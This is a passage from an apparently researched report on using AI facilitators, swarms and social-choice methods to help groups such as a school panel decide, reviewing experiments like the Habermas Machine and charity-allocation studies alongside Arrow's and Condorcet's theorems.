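Only the public facilitator significantly increased the number of private facts that members mentioned about A. Both kinds of facilitator led members to post almost 60 percent more messages agreeing with a choice, after adjusting for how much each group talked.

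### Better evidence or readier agreement?

The counts of unanimous groups, which follow from the odds ratios in the study, suggest that much of the gain came from groups agreeing more often. Among unanimous groups, 65 percent were right without a facilitator, 70 percent with a facilitator that sent private messages and 68 percent with one that sent public messages. Unanimous votes were much more common with a facilitator, but hardly more reliable. The number of groups that voted unanimously for the wrong candidate also rose slightly, from 8 without a facilitator to 11 with private messages and 12 with public ones.

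The transcripts support the same conclusion. For each group, the researchers counted how many members had enough evidence, from what they had read and what others had posted, to see that A was best. At least two members had enough evidence in 23 groups with a public facilitator, 18 with no facilitator, and only 13 with private messages. Yet groups with private messages succeeded as often as those with a public facilitator.

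Groups where at most one member had the evidence succeeded 21 percent of the time without a facilitator, 43 percent with a public one and 45 percent with private messages. If the groups with a public facilitator had used their evidence no better than the groups without one, about 16 of the 46 would have succeeded instead of 26. On these small numbers, the extra facts explain little of the gain.

The gain still has some value, because about three quarters of the additional unanimous votes were for A, when random agreement would have produced a third. One member of each group favoured A from the start, and the facilitator may have helped that member persuade the other two. But majority rule requires only two of the three votes, so facilitation would have helped much less under that rule if many of the split groups had voted two to one for A.

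Reaching agreement more easily could also harm the school panel, whose recommendation should include the minority's position. If a facilitator's summaries made the pupil feel the matter was settled, they might drop an objection that nobody had answered.

The facilitator's instructions for the public version listed which attributes each member alone had read about, though not the ratings. It would lack this advantage on a real panel. Nobody could tell the school panel's facilitator in advance that the counsellor had read about a trial in a neighbouring district. The study also didn't test the summaries, the nudges and the devil's advocate messages separately, so it's unclear which had the most effect.

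If the panel does use a facilitator, public messages are probably better. Participants rated the public version higher on seven of eight questions about its usefulness, and some who got private messages disliked that everyone was reading something different.

### More facts without better decisions

*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, a 2025 experiment, had a less encouraging result. Its 1,475 participants formed 281 groups of five, and each group had ten minutes to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. Of the ten facts about each city, the good outnumbered the bad by 6 for the best city and by 2 for the runner-up, but the facts that each member saw made the runner-up look best.

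Each group worked under one of four conditions. Some had no facilitator, and some saw a single reminder at the start that people might have different information. Others had an extra participant with no special training as the facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o as the facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. The human and AI facilitators had the same instructions to make sure that everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither received any facts about the cities.

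The AI did get more facts into the discussion. Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with none, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. The human facilitators and the reminder had no significant effect. One likely reason for the AI's effect is that it addressed a particular member in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for human facilitators. Every member contributed at least one fact in 61 percent of the AI's groups, compared with 39 percent of the groups without a facilitator.

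Decisions did not improve. A majority chose the best city in 31 percent of groups with no facilitator, 21 percent with the reminder, 30 percent with a human facilitator and 23 percent with the AI. These differences could be due to chance. Still, with 70 groups in each condition, the AI is unlikely to have raised the success rate by more than about 6 percentage points over having no facilitator.

The researchers also worked out which city each group would have chosen if it had added up the pros and cons its members mentioned. The best city would have won in 63 percent of groups with the AI facilitator and 60 percent of groups with no facilitator, so the additional facts rarely changed which city the evidence favoured. Most groups didn't follow the evidence they had. Facts about the runner-up, which everyone had liked from the start, influenced the choice far more than facts about the best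 city. The AI had been told to keep a tally of pros and cons, but that evidently wasn't enough to correct the imbalance.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The most important difference is probably what the members believed at the start. In the hiring task they disagreed, and one of them was already right. In the city task all five leaned towards the same wrong answer, so new facts had to overturn a shared view. Stasser and Titus's groups with partial profiles also needed members who already preferred the best candidate. A facilitator that makes agreement easier can help a divided group settle on the right answer, but if the members already share a wrong answer, it may only help them settle on it faster.

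The hiring task also gave members a clear rule, to count the exceptional ratings, while in the city task they had to judge how much high humidity should count against a city. The facilitators also differed. GPT-5, a stronger model than GPT-4o, stepped in only when a message seemed useful and argued against early agreement. GPT-4o posted on a timer and mostly asked for facts and summarised them. Finally, success required a unanimous vote in the hiring study but only a majority in the city study, so making members readier to agree would have raised the success rate more in the hiring study.

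The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered most. The school panel could at least find out which kind of group it resembles by asking members privately for their views before the discussion. If nearly everyone already opposes alerts, a facilitator that only collects more facts is unlikely to change the outcome, even if those facts should change it.

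### An AI that holds some of the facts

An AI system can also join a group as a member and, unlike a facilitator, bring facts that the others don't have. In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) gave 81 student teams a hidden profile task, choosing the best of four airline pilots. Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and had all 40 facts about the candidates. In the remaining teams, Alex replaced one of the three people and had only that person's share of the facts. The students knew that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

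| Team | Private facts mentioned | Teams that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 39% | 28.0% |
| Two people and Alex with part of the facts | 58% | 28.6% |
| Three people and Alex with all the facts | 79% | 67.9% |

Teams whose chatbot had some of the facts brought up considerably more private information than teams without AI, but they were no more likely to choose the best pilot. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time. As in the city experiment, sharing more facts didn't help by itself. Eight of these teams chose correctly, and each had a member who had preferred the best pilot before the discussion.

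Zercher and colleagues think the explanation is trust. When Alex had all the information, somebody in the room could confirm each fact it gave. When Alex had facts that nobody else had, the students questioned it more, trusted it somewhat less and tended to fall back on their first preferences. Groups of people are also suspicious of a fact that only one member can vouch for, so an AI with unique information may face even more suspicion.

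Much of the difference has a simpler explanation, however. When Alex had all the facts, it could recommend the right pilot, and 79 percent of teams took its advice. When it had only some of the facts, it recommended a wrong one, and 41 percent of teams took its advice. The fully informed Alex was more an adviser that had read everything than a link between people. The school panel could have such an adviser if all its members uploaded their documents before the meeting, but the counsellor would still have to realise that the report on the trial was worth uploading.

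### Conversational swarms

Rosenberg proposes using AI as a link on a much larger scale, with surrogate agents connecting subgroups of about four to seven people. His company, Unanimous AI, calls the method conversational swarm intelligence or Hyperchat AI and runs it on a chat platform called Thinkscape.

Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, describe how the system chooses what to pass on. Each point consists of a forecast, a reason for or against it, and an estimate of how confident its supporters are. A central program tracks what each subgroup has heard and which way it is leaning. It then sends each subgroup's surrogate an unfamiliar point, chosen to challenge the subgroup's current view as strongly as possible. This is a more promising form of dissent than telling an agent to object, because the objections come from people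 who hold them and include their reasons, but it can still make a subgroup doubt a view that was right.

The system also decides how much each person's view counts, even though the surrogates have no vote. An AI model reads everyone's messages, estimates how strongly each person supports each option, and averages these estimates into the group's answer. If the counsellor writes that "the trial was small, but it went badly" and the lawyer writes that alerts are "far too risky", the lawyer's view may count for more because the lawyer sounds surer.

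The same evidence can also be counted more than once. The program avoids sending a subgroup the same point twice, but one striking point can still persuade people in every subgroup. The final average includes all of these people, so fourteen subgroups could seem to have independently reached a view that rests on the counsellor's small trial.

### How accurate are the swarms?

The company that sells the method has run most of the tests, sometimes with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023), 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photograph. The average of their separate survey answers was off by 25 percent. When the same people discussed the question in 47 linked subgroups, their answer was off by 12 percent. The test used only one jar, so luck could explain the improvement. The researchers also used the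 mean of the survey answers, and the median might have been a fairer comparison.

In *Towards Collective Superintelligence*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues gave groups of about 35 people a standard visual reasoning test, with four minutes per question. The groups got 80.5 percent of the questions right, compared with 45.7 percent for people who took the test alone. To estimate how well voting would do, the researchers repeatedly drew solo answers at random, sorted them into simulated subgroups and took the most popular answer. These votes were right 64.1 percent of the time.

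The remaining gap of 16 points is substantial, but it doesn't show that the surrogates helped, because it compares people who took the test alone with people who discussed each question with four others. On a visual puzzle, someone who spots the pattern can point it out to the rest, so ordinary discussion in separate groups of five might have produced much of the gain. To find out, the researchers would have had to run the same subgroups with the surrogates switched off and combine their answers.

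Sports forecasts are a harder test because nobody can demonstrate the answer in advance. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2024), groups of 25 to 30 people picked fantasy football players over 11 weeks and did better than 66 percent of people who answered a survey alone. Rosenberg also reports that groups of 25 reached the 73rd percentile in a ten-week fantasy baseball test that included agents supplying statistics. In both tests, the groups did better than a typical individual, which is an easy standard for a group to meet.

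The basketball study by Rosenberg and colleagues used a tougher comparison. Groups of 25 to 30 fans predicted 56 games "against the spread", where bookmakers give the weaker team enough extra points to make each side about equally likely to win the bet. The groups got 31 of 50 forecasts right, or 62 percent, after six were excluded as too close to call. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6 percent of the time.

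Unanimous AI (2026) announced in a press release that these groups had outperformed Polymarket, an online market for betting on events. Polymarket was right on 55 percent of the same 50 games, so the groups led by only three or four games. When the researchers left out the 12 forecasts with the slowest conversations, the groups' accuracy rose to 68 percent, but their lead over Polymarket still narrowly missed statistical significance.

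### Agents that bring in outside facts

A newer test from the company has a better control group, but it examines a different use of AI. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) had groups of four or five baseball fans discuss 34 games. In half the discussions, a "scouting agent" followed the chat, searched the internet for facts the group seemed to lack, and posted them unprompted. The agent switched rooms after every question, so the same groups made forecasts with and without it.

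When groups predicted the winner, the agent raised their accuracy from 60.0 to 76.4 percent. When they predicted whether the total number of runs would be above or below the bookmakers' line, it made no significant difference. Schumann and colleagues suggest that these participants may have known too little about run totals for discussion to produce better than random results. However, the difference between the two kinds of question fell just short of statistical significance, so the agent's effect may vary less than it appears to.

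The control groups could also talk, so discussion alone can't explain the gain on winners. The gain may come from the new facts, or from having another participant who prompts people to reconsider. Some of it could also come from other people's forecasts, if the agent found bookmakers' odds or published predictions online. Unlike surrogates, scouting agents can lead several rooms into the same mistake without any contact between the rooms, if the agents all find the same misleading article.

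### What a successful swarm would say about density

Even strong results for conversational swarms would not show that connecting everyone to everyone helps. In the reasoning test, 35 people were split into seven subgroups of five, so only about 12 percent of the possible pairs of people were directly linked. The AI surrogates were all connected to one another, but each person read only what the four others in their subgroup wrote and a selection of what everyone else had written.

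One of the company's studies, *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* by Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, did compare this arrangement with a fully connected group. Two groups of about 75 people looked for new uses for traffic cones and toilet plungers. Each group did one task in a single chat room and the other in 15 linked subgroups. Of the 147 people who completed a survey, 75 percent preferred the subgroups, and most felt better heard there. The researchers didn't rate the ideas, so the study doesn't show which format produced better ones.

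People may well have preferred the subgroups because a chat with 74 others is hard to follow. The school panel has only eight people, few enough for one conversation if its four agents don't post too many messages. If the panel split into two rooms of four, it could test the surrogates with little extra work. Each room would write down its answer before the surrogates passed any points between the rooms, and the panel would then check whether the exchange added new facts or only increased agreement.

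## What it would mean to combine values

The school panel cannot learn from data how much a pupil's privacy should weigh against a parent's wish to know. This rules out many ways of improving a group's answer. Learned weights, for example, require past questions with known answers, and nobody has such questions for privacy.

Averaging values also lacks the usual justification for averaging, that errors cancel, because two people's values may differ without either being wrong. Suppose a parent would accept 20 false alarms to get one pupil help in time, and the pupil would accept two. Their average, 11, might be a fair compromise or a number neither wants, depending on what the panel is trying to produce.

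### Three views of a group judgement

On one view, there is a morally right way for the chatbot to treat distressed pupils, and the panel members' opinions are evidence about what it is. The panel makes an error if it chooses a different way, even if all twelve members agree.

On another view, the group judgement summarises what the members prefer. The panel can then be wrong only about those preferences, for instance by misreading them, leaving some people out or counting others twice. *Justice After Identity* (2026) objects that preferences can be prejudiced, uninformed or self-defeating, and treats them as evidence about how an AI should behave but not as the final standard.

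The group judgement could also be an agreement all members can accept, even if it is nobody's first choice. An error is then a term of the agreement that somebody has good reason to reject or accepted only under pressure. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe a 2025 proposal of this kind by Zhi-Xuan and others, in which everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiates the standards it should follow.

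Suppose seven of the panel's eight people put privacy first, and all seven got the idea from the same newspaper column. If the panel is estimating a moral truth, their agreement is little more evidence than one opinion would be. If it is summarising preferences, each of their preferences still counts in full, because each person will have to live with the chatbot. If it is looking for an agreement, their shared view is a starting point.

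In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues raise this problem about the people who rate AI answers. A developer might give less weight to raters who influenced one another, but that conflicts with the democratic rule that every vote counts equally. The panel could reasonably discount shared sources when it estimates the number of false alarms and still count everyone equally when it decides how bad a false alarm is.

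Some correlation among members' values is a defect on any of these views. If the four AI agents share a leaning because they run on the same model, counting them as four members misrepresents what people want. The same goes for a person who puts privacy first only because everyone else did.

### Can a majority find a moral truth?

The best-known argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It applies when a group votes between two options, one of which is right, and each member votes independently with the same chance, above one half, of being right. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises as an odd-numbered group grows, and approaches certainty.

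If each member is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann write in *Jury Theorems* that the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems is that an objectively correct option exists. The theorems therefore support majority voting on values only if there are moral truths.

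Even if moral questions have right answers, people may not get them right more than half the time. A shared false assumption can make even people with some moral insight do worse than a coin toss. Large majorities in many societies once accepted slavery, and adding more voters who shared that view would only have made the wrong answer more certain to win. The panel has no answer key for checking whether its members are right more than half the time.

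Independence is just as doubtful, since people get many of their moral views from the same families, schools and religions. In a 2016 working paper, also called *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that independence and competence are in tension. Studying the same evidence and arguments can make members more competent, but it also exposes them to the same errors.

Suppose each member of a group is right 80 percent of the time on four fifths of moral questions, and 30 percent of the time on the rest, where a shared upbringing misleads them. Each is right 70 percent of the time overall, well above one half. Yet if the group is very large, its majority would be right on nearly all of the first kind of question and wrong on nearly all of the second, so its accuracy would level off at 80 percent. A majority of informed people may still be some evidence about a moral question, but nobody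 can say how strong.

### Three people, three goals

Summarising preferences doesn't require a moral truth, but it has its own problem. Suppose three panel members rank three goals for the chatbot: safety (noticing pupils in danger), privacy and teaching.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellor | Safety | Privacy | Teaching |
| Pupil | Privacy | Teaching | Safety |
| Teacher | Teaching | Safety | Privacy |

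The counsellor and the teacher prefer safety to privacy. The counsellor and the pupil prefer privacy to teaching. The pupil and the teacher prefer teaching to safety. Each member's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

Whoever sets the order of the votes can then choose the winner. If the panel votes first on safety against privacy and then on the winner against teaching, teaching wins. If it starts with privacy against teaching, safety wins.

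*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates how often such circles would arise when people rank AI answers. With three answers, about 6 percent of the ways to divide people among the six possible rankings produce a circle. Under the paper's statistical assumptions, a circle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Real preferences may follow more of a pattern, though. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), by List, Luskin and colleagues, cites several researchers who argue that circles are rare in practice.

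A cleverer voting rule can't avoid the problem without giving something else up. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a rule for combining rankings might have to meet:

- It works whatever rankings the members have.
- It always produces a group ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
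- There is no member whose preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.

With three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on pairs fails the second. The Borda count, which here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third, fails the last. In the example, every goal gets three points. If the pupil moves teaching to third place, safety rises to four points while privacy stays at three, so safety now ranks above privacy even though nobody changed how they rank those two against each other.

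Many rules in use do without that last condition, but they can pick different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which three well-known rules pick three different winners.

Arrow's theorem is less of a problem for the other two views. If there is one correct ranking of the goals, the circle just means that at least two of the three members are wrong. Members looking for an agreement need only one arrangement they can all accept, so they don't have to rank everything.

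The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings. Arrow saw no sense in adding one person's strength of feeling to another's. The panel could instead ask members to grade each goal from 0 to 10, but it would have to assume that the pupil's 9 means the same as the teacher's.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Majorities can also be inconsistent about reasons. Suppose the panel must decide whether the chatbot should refuse to write a pupil's essay. All members agree that refusing is right if the request is harmful and refusing would prevent the harm, and wrong otherwise.

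| | Is the request harmful? | Would refusing prevent any harm? | Should the chatbot refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Parent | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The engineer thinks the pupil would use another chatbot. The parent thinks pupils can learn from a model essay. Each member's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a different majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

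This is the discursive dilemma, and it can also arise under procedures other than majority voting. List and Pettit (2001) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure that meets a few minimal conditions gives consistent group judgements in every case.

The panel could vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, or vote only on the conclusion. If there is a right answer, the two methods tend to produce different mistakes. Suppose members judge each premise correctly 70 percent of the time, independently. When both premises are true, the panel correctly refuses 61 percent of the time if it votes on the premises and 49 percent if it votes on the conclusion. When both are false, it correctly avoids refusing 95 percent of the time if it votes on the premises and 98 percent if it votes on the conclusion.

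If the panel wants an agreement, it also has to consider what its members can defend. If it votes on the premises, the district can publish reasons for a refusal, but two of the three members oppose it.

### How discussion can help

Both problems become easier if members' views fit along a single line. The economist Duncan Black showed this for rankings in 1948, and List (2002) proved it for the discursive dilemma in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*.

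Suppose the panel is choosing among no alerts, alerts in emergencies only, and alerts for milder signs too. These options form a line from fewest alerts to most. Members' preferences are single-peaked if each member has a favourite point on the line and likes the options less the further they are from it. The pupil wants no alerts, the counsellor wants emergencies only, and the parent wants milder signs included. Emergencies only is the middle member's favourite, and it beats either alternative by two votes to one. With an odd number of members, single-peaked preferences never produce a circle.

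Safety, privacy and teaching don't fit on such a line. Whichever goal goes in the middle, one of the three members ranks it last.

List and colleagues used nine Deliberative Polls to test whether discussion brings people onto a common line. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Before and after, participants ranked the options on 13 issues, from electricity supply in Texas to whether Australia should become a republic. For each issue, the researchers looked for the line that fitted the largest share of participants.

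That share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose from 52 to 80 percent for a question about sharing tax revenue among towns around New Haven, Connecticut. It hardly changed on the three issues that had already received the most public attention. On the issues with a knowledge test, the share rose by 15 points among participants who knew more after the weekend and by 5 among the rest, which suggests that learning played a part.

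Participants more often came to agree on what their disagreement was about than on which option was best. Agreement on the best option, measured by how concentrated people's first choices were, rose on only four of the 13 issues.

The study gives evidence that discussion brings people closer to a condition under which circles can't occur, but it doesn't show discussion breaking a circle. On all 13 issues, some option already won or tied every majority comparison before the weekend.

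### How agreement can hide a minority

Conformity can also stop majority votes from running in a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary committee member called Zelig, who has no views of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three, Zelig and his neighbour always form a majority, so no circle arises.

An orderly group ranking doesn't show that discussion went well. Suppose the pupil is nervous about contradicting adults and copies the teacher's ranking. The panel now puts teaching first, safety second and privacy last. The circle is gone, but the goal the pupil cares about most, privacy, is at the bottom.

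Deliberative Polls have some protection against this. Moderators try to stop anyone from dominating and don't steer people towards consensus. Participants finish by filling in a questionnaire and don't have to reach a joint decision. The school panel has to produce a joint recommendation. If it also uses an AI facilitator, which in one experiment made groups more willing to agree, the results from Deliberative Polls may not apply to it.

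Even sincere agreement on a line can leave people out. If the panel comes to see the issue as how many alerts to send, the line doesn't capture the pupil's worry about who can read the messages. Across the six sets of Texas electricity policies, the best line still did not fit 31 to 50 percent of participants after discussion. Some may have been confused, and others may have cared about something the line left out. The panel could have members rank the goals privately before and after talking, then ask anyone whose ranking changed why it did.

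### Training AI on people who disagree

AI developers already combine many people's values, often without choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of AI answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the AI to give answers that this model scores highly. This method handles values as if they were facts because, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, it assumes each answer has one true score and treats disagreement as noise.

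*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, the standard training method ranks answers exactly as a voting rule called the Borda count would. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

It also makes the result depend on near-copies. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins. Now add a reworded version of B that everyone likes slightly less than B. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and the copy gets 40, so B wins even though nobody has changed their mind. This matters because AI models often produce several versions of the same answer.

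Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, with help from social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. Developers could ask several people to rank each set of answers, then combine the rankings with an explicit rule. Some rules resist exaggeration. Suppose two raters give an answer 6 out of 10, and a third, who thinks it deserves 3, gives it 0 to pull the result down. The average falls from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. If people disagree deeply, developers could build several AI systems instead of one.

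Conitzer and colleagues expect such methods to be fairer, to give more accurate feedback on factual questions and to be more widely accepted. These benefits roughly match the three views of a group judgement, but one rule may not provide all three. For example, a rule that gives experts more weight might be more accurate but less fair.

Kazeev and Phan reply that people's combined preferences are the wrong target, however well a rule combines them. For example, raters often reward flattery over correction. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to allow different values only within those limits. They also distrust negotiated standards, because the negotiators may hold values that violate the limits.

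Such limits would stop the school panel from voting for a chatbot that lies to pupils. But Kazeev and Phan accept that the limits leave many value trade-offs open, probably including the one between privacy and safety. The panel would still need a way to combine its members' views on that trade-off. Somebody also has to set the limits, and people disagree about what those should be.

A well-chosen rule can also fail in training. In practice, a reward model has to score all answers with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that this can make it rank an answer that every rater prefers below the alternative. Further training can amplify majority views. If each person makes only one comparison, the data can't distinguish people who hardly care from people split between strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough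 to tell them apart.

Halpern and colleagues discuss lotteries as a way to handle circles. In the panel's example, safety, privacy and teaching would each get a one-third chance of coming first. A chatbot that answers thousands of questions could vary its answers this way. A district would find it harder to tell a parent that a lottery decided whether they heard about their child's distress.

According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), developers and researchers still rarely use social choice methods in training from human feedback. The arguments for these methods therefore rely mostly on proofs and small examples, and there is little evidence about how people would judge an AI system trained with them.

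## What happens when groups use AI to decide about values

Value judgements can't be checked against a list of correct answers, so researchers who test AI help with them measure how far people agree afterwards, whose views shaped the result and how people felt about the process. These measures can give conflicting results, as they did when groups used AI to help them give away money.

### Dividing money between charities

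In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had groups of three divide $7,200 among nine charities, with causes ranging from eye care in India to rainforests. Each group had three rounds, each covering three of the charities. In each round, members divided a budget privately, chatted online for five minutes, and then divided it privately again. The group's decision was the average of the three members' final answers. The researchers count 879 participants, but some people took part twice, so there were 846 individuals.

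The smaller of two studies compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, all with the same short instructions. The larger one, with 225 groups, used only Gemini. Each group had a round with no facilitator, a round in which Gemini summarised the discussion, and a round in which it stepped in when it detected a common problem, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

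Neither kind of facilitator significantly raised agreement, but there was little room for it to rise. The median group scored 100 out of 100 for agreement after discussion. The researchers also rewarded agreement by giving groups that agreed more closely more say over where the money went. A member could therefore gain by moving towards the others without being persuaded by their arguments.

The AI facilitators changed where some of the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less when Gemini watched for problems and 3.8 points less when it summarised. An equal split would give each charity 33 percent, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and with nine charities and two facilitators, about one of the 18 comparisons would look significant by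 chance. But both of these shifts were far too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

The facilitator could have this effect without arguing against the charity. In the transcripts, facilitators often repeated splits that members had proposed, including unusual ones. If one member suggests giving the Fund 10 percent and the facilitator lists that figure in a summary, the group reads it twice, the second time from an apparently neutral source. Parisi and colleagues think this repetition caused the shifts, but they did not test it by stopping the facilitator from repeating numbers.

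Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many praised it for making sure everyone was heard, but their ratings and messages don't show that anything changed.

| Larger study | No facilitator | Summarises | Watches for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality (variance in messages per person) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

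The finding that people felt more included comes from their written reasons for preferring a facilitator, 196 of which mentioned inclusion. The ratings they gave right after each round did not rise. People may have mentioned inclusion because they had seen the facilitator trying to include people. Equal numbers of messages wouldn't prove equal influence either, since one short message can decide a discussion.

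In the smaller study, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote over 500 words per discussion, about five times as much as the three people combined. People still preferred them to Haiku, which wrote less than half as much. If the school panel chose a facilitator by satisfaction survey, it might pick the one that gave its members the least chance to talk.

The panel's disagreement is also deeper than those in this experiment. The charity groups all had the same information and little reason to quarrel, whereas the pupil and the parents want different things from the chatbot. Five minutes is too short to show how a facilitator would handle such a conflict.

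### How the Habermas Machine works

Another Google DeepMind system, the Habermas Machine, involves no conversation. It writes a statement that a group of people with different opinions can endorse (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach agreement through reasoned public discussion.

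Suppose the school panel's eight people used it to decide whether the chatbot should alert parents.

1. Each person privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's paragraph and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best few drafts.
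5. The people rank those drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft and select revised statements, which the people rank again.
7. Everyone chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

Most groups in the experiments had five members and took about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs and prevents near-copies of a draft from splitting its votes.

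Predicting people's rankings is the most unusual step. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that the system infers these preferences instead of asking for them. People vote only on the drafts selected using these predictions. If the second model misread the pupil's paragraph, it might discard the one draft the pupil would have liked, and nobody on the panel would know.

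When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that this simulated election mattered most for how strongly people endorsed the result. In a later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions.

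### More agreement, and where it came from

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus for statements that the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 percent of the time. That lead is modest, given that the mediators weren't professionals, but the machine needed only seconds to write each statement.

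People preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the first one about two thirds of the time. To check whether they preferred it only because they had put more work into it, the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received only some of them. People gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques.

People's own positions also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight points. That is as if one group in five had gone from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change in a comparison group where people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

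The AI may not be the only cause of the agreement. When groups preferred the human mediator's statement, their positions converged in much the same way. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the agreement may come from the process itself, in which each person writes privately to a mediator who then proposes a common text. If so, the school panel could get some of the benefit by asking a trusted teacher to mediate.

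### How the statements treated the minority

Tessler and colleagues also measured how much each statement reflected the minority's position. They used a program to turn each opinion and statement into a list of numbers, which let them place it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". If the majority's opinions average 1 on that line, the minority's average 0, and the statement lands at 0.7, the minority has a weight of 0.3.

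Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, slightly more than their share. This is probably because the first statements leaned towards the majority, and minorities then wrote critiques asking for changes.

Although the statements made more room for dissent, people on average ended closer to the majority's view than they had started. The majority also grew more often than the minority did, in 29 to 32 percent of rounds compared with 20 to 26 percent.

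People may have moved towards the majority because it usually had better arguments. They may also have been conforming, since a group statement may reveal which view most members hold. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people moved further towards the majority when more of the statements they saw leaned that way, and found no such link. This makes repetition alone a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show whether people were persuaded or conformed.

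Most participants came from an online research platform, but Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. After three weekly sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison had risen from 60 to 75 percent. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country had risen from 39 to 51 percent, while views on Brexit had not changed.

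Separate groups moved in the same direction on five of the nine questions, so the AI may have been pushing them. The researchers found no significant relationship between the slant of the statements and the direction people moved, but with only 200 people, the test could have missed a small effect.

### What critics and later tests add

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a short summary from the research group MINT, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg worry that people trusted the machine because it seemed objective, without understanding the choices its designers had made, such as how to combine the rankings. The comparison with human mediators can't rule this out.

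Other people may trust such a system too little. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. But unlike the British participants, they had not seen any of an AI's work.

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the machine's design treats agreement as the goal, has people take part in private, and limits them to writing opinions and rating texts. In a discussion, the pupil could ask the parent what they would do with an alert, and the answer might change both their minds. The machine has no step where that can happen. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), another critic, Volpe, adds that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

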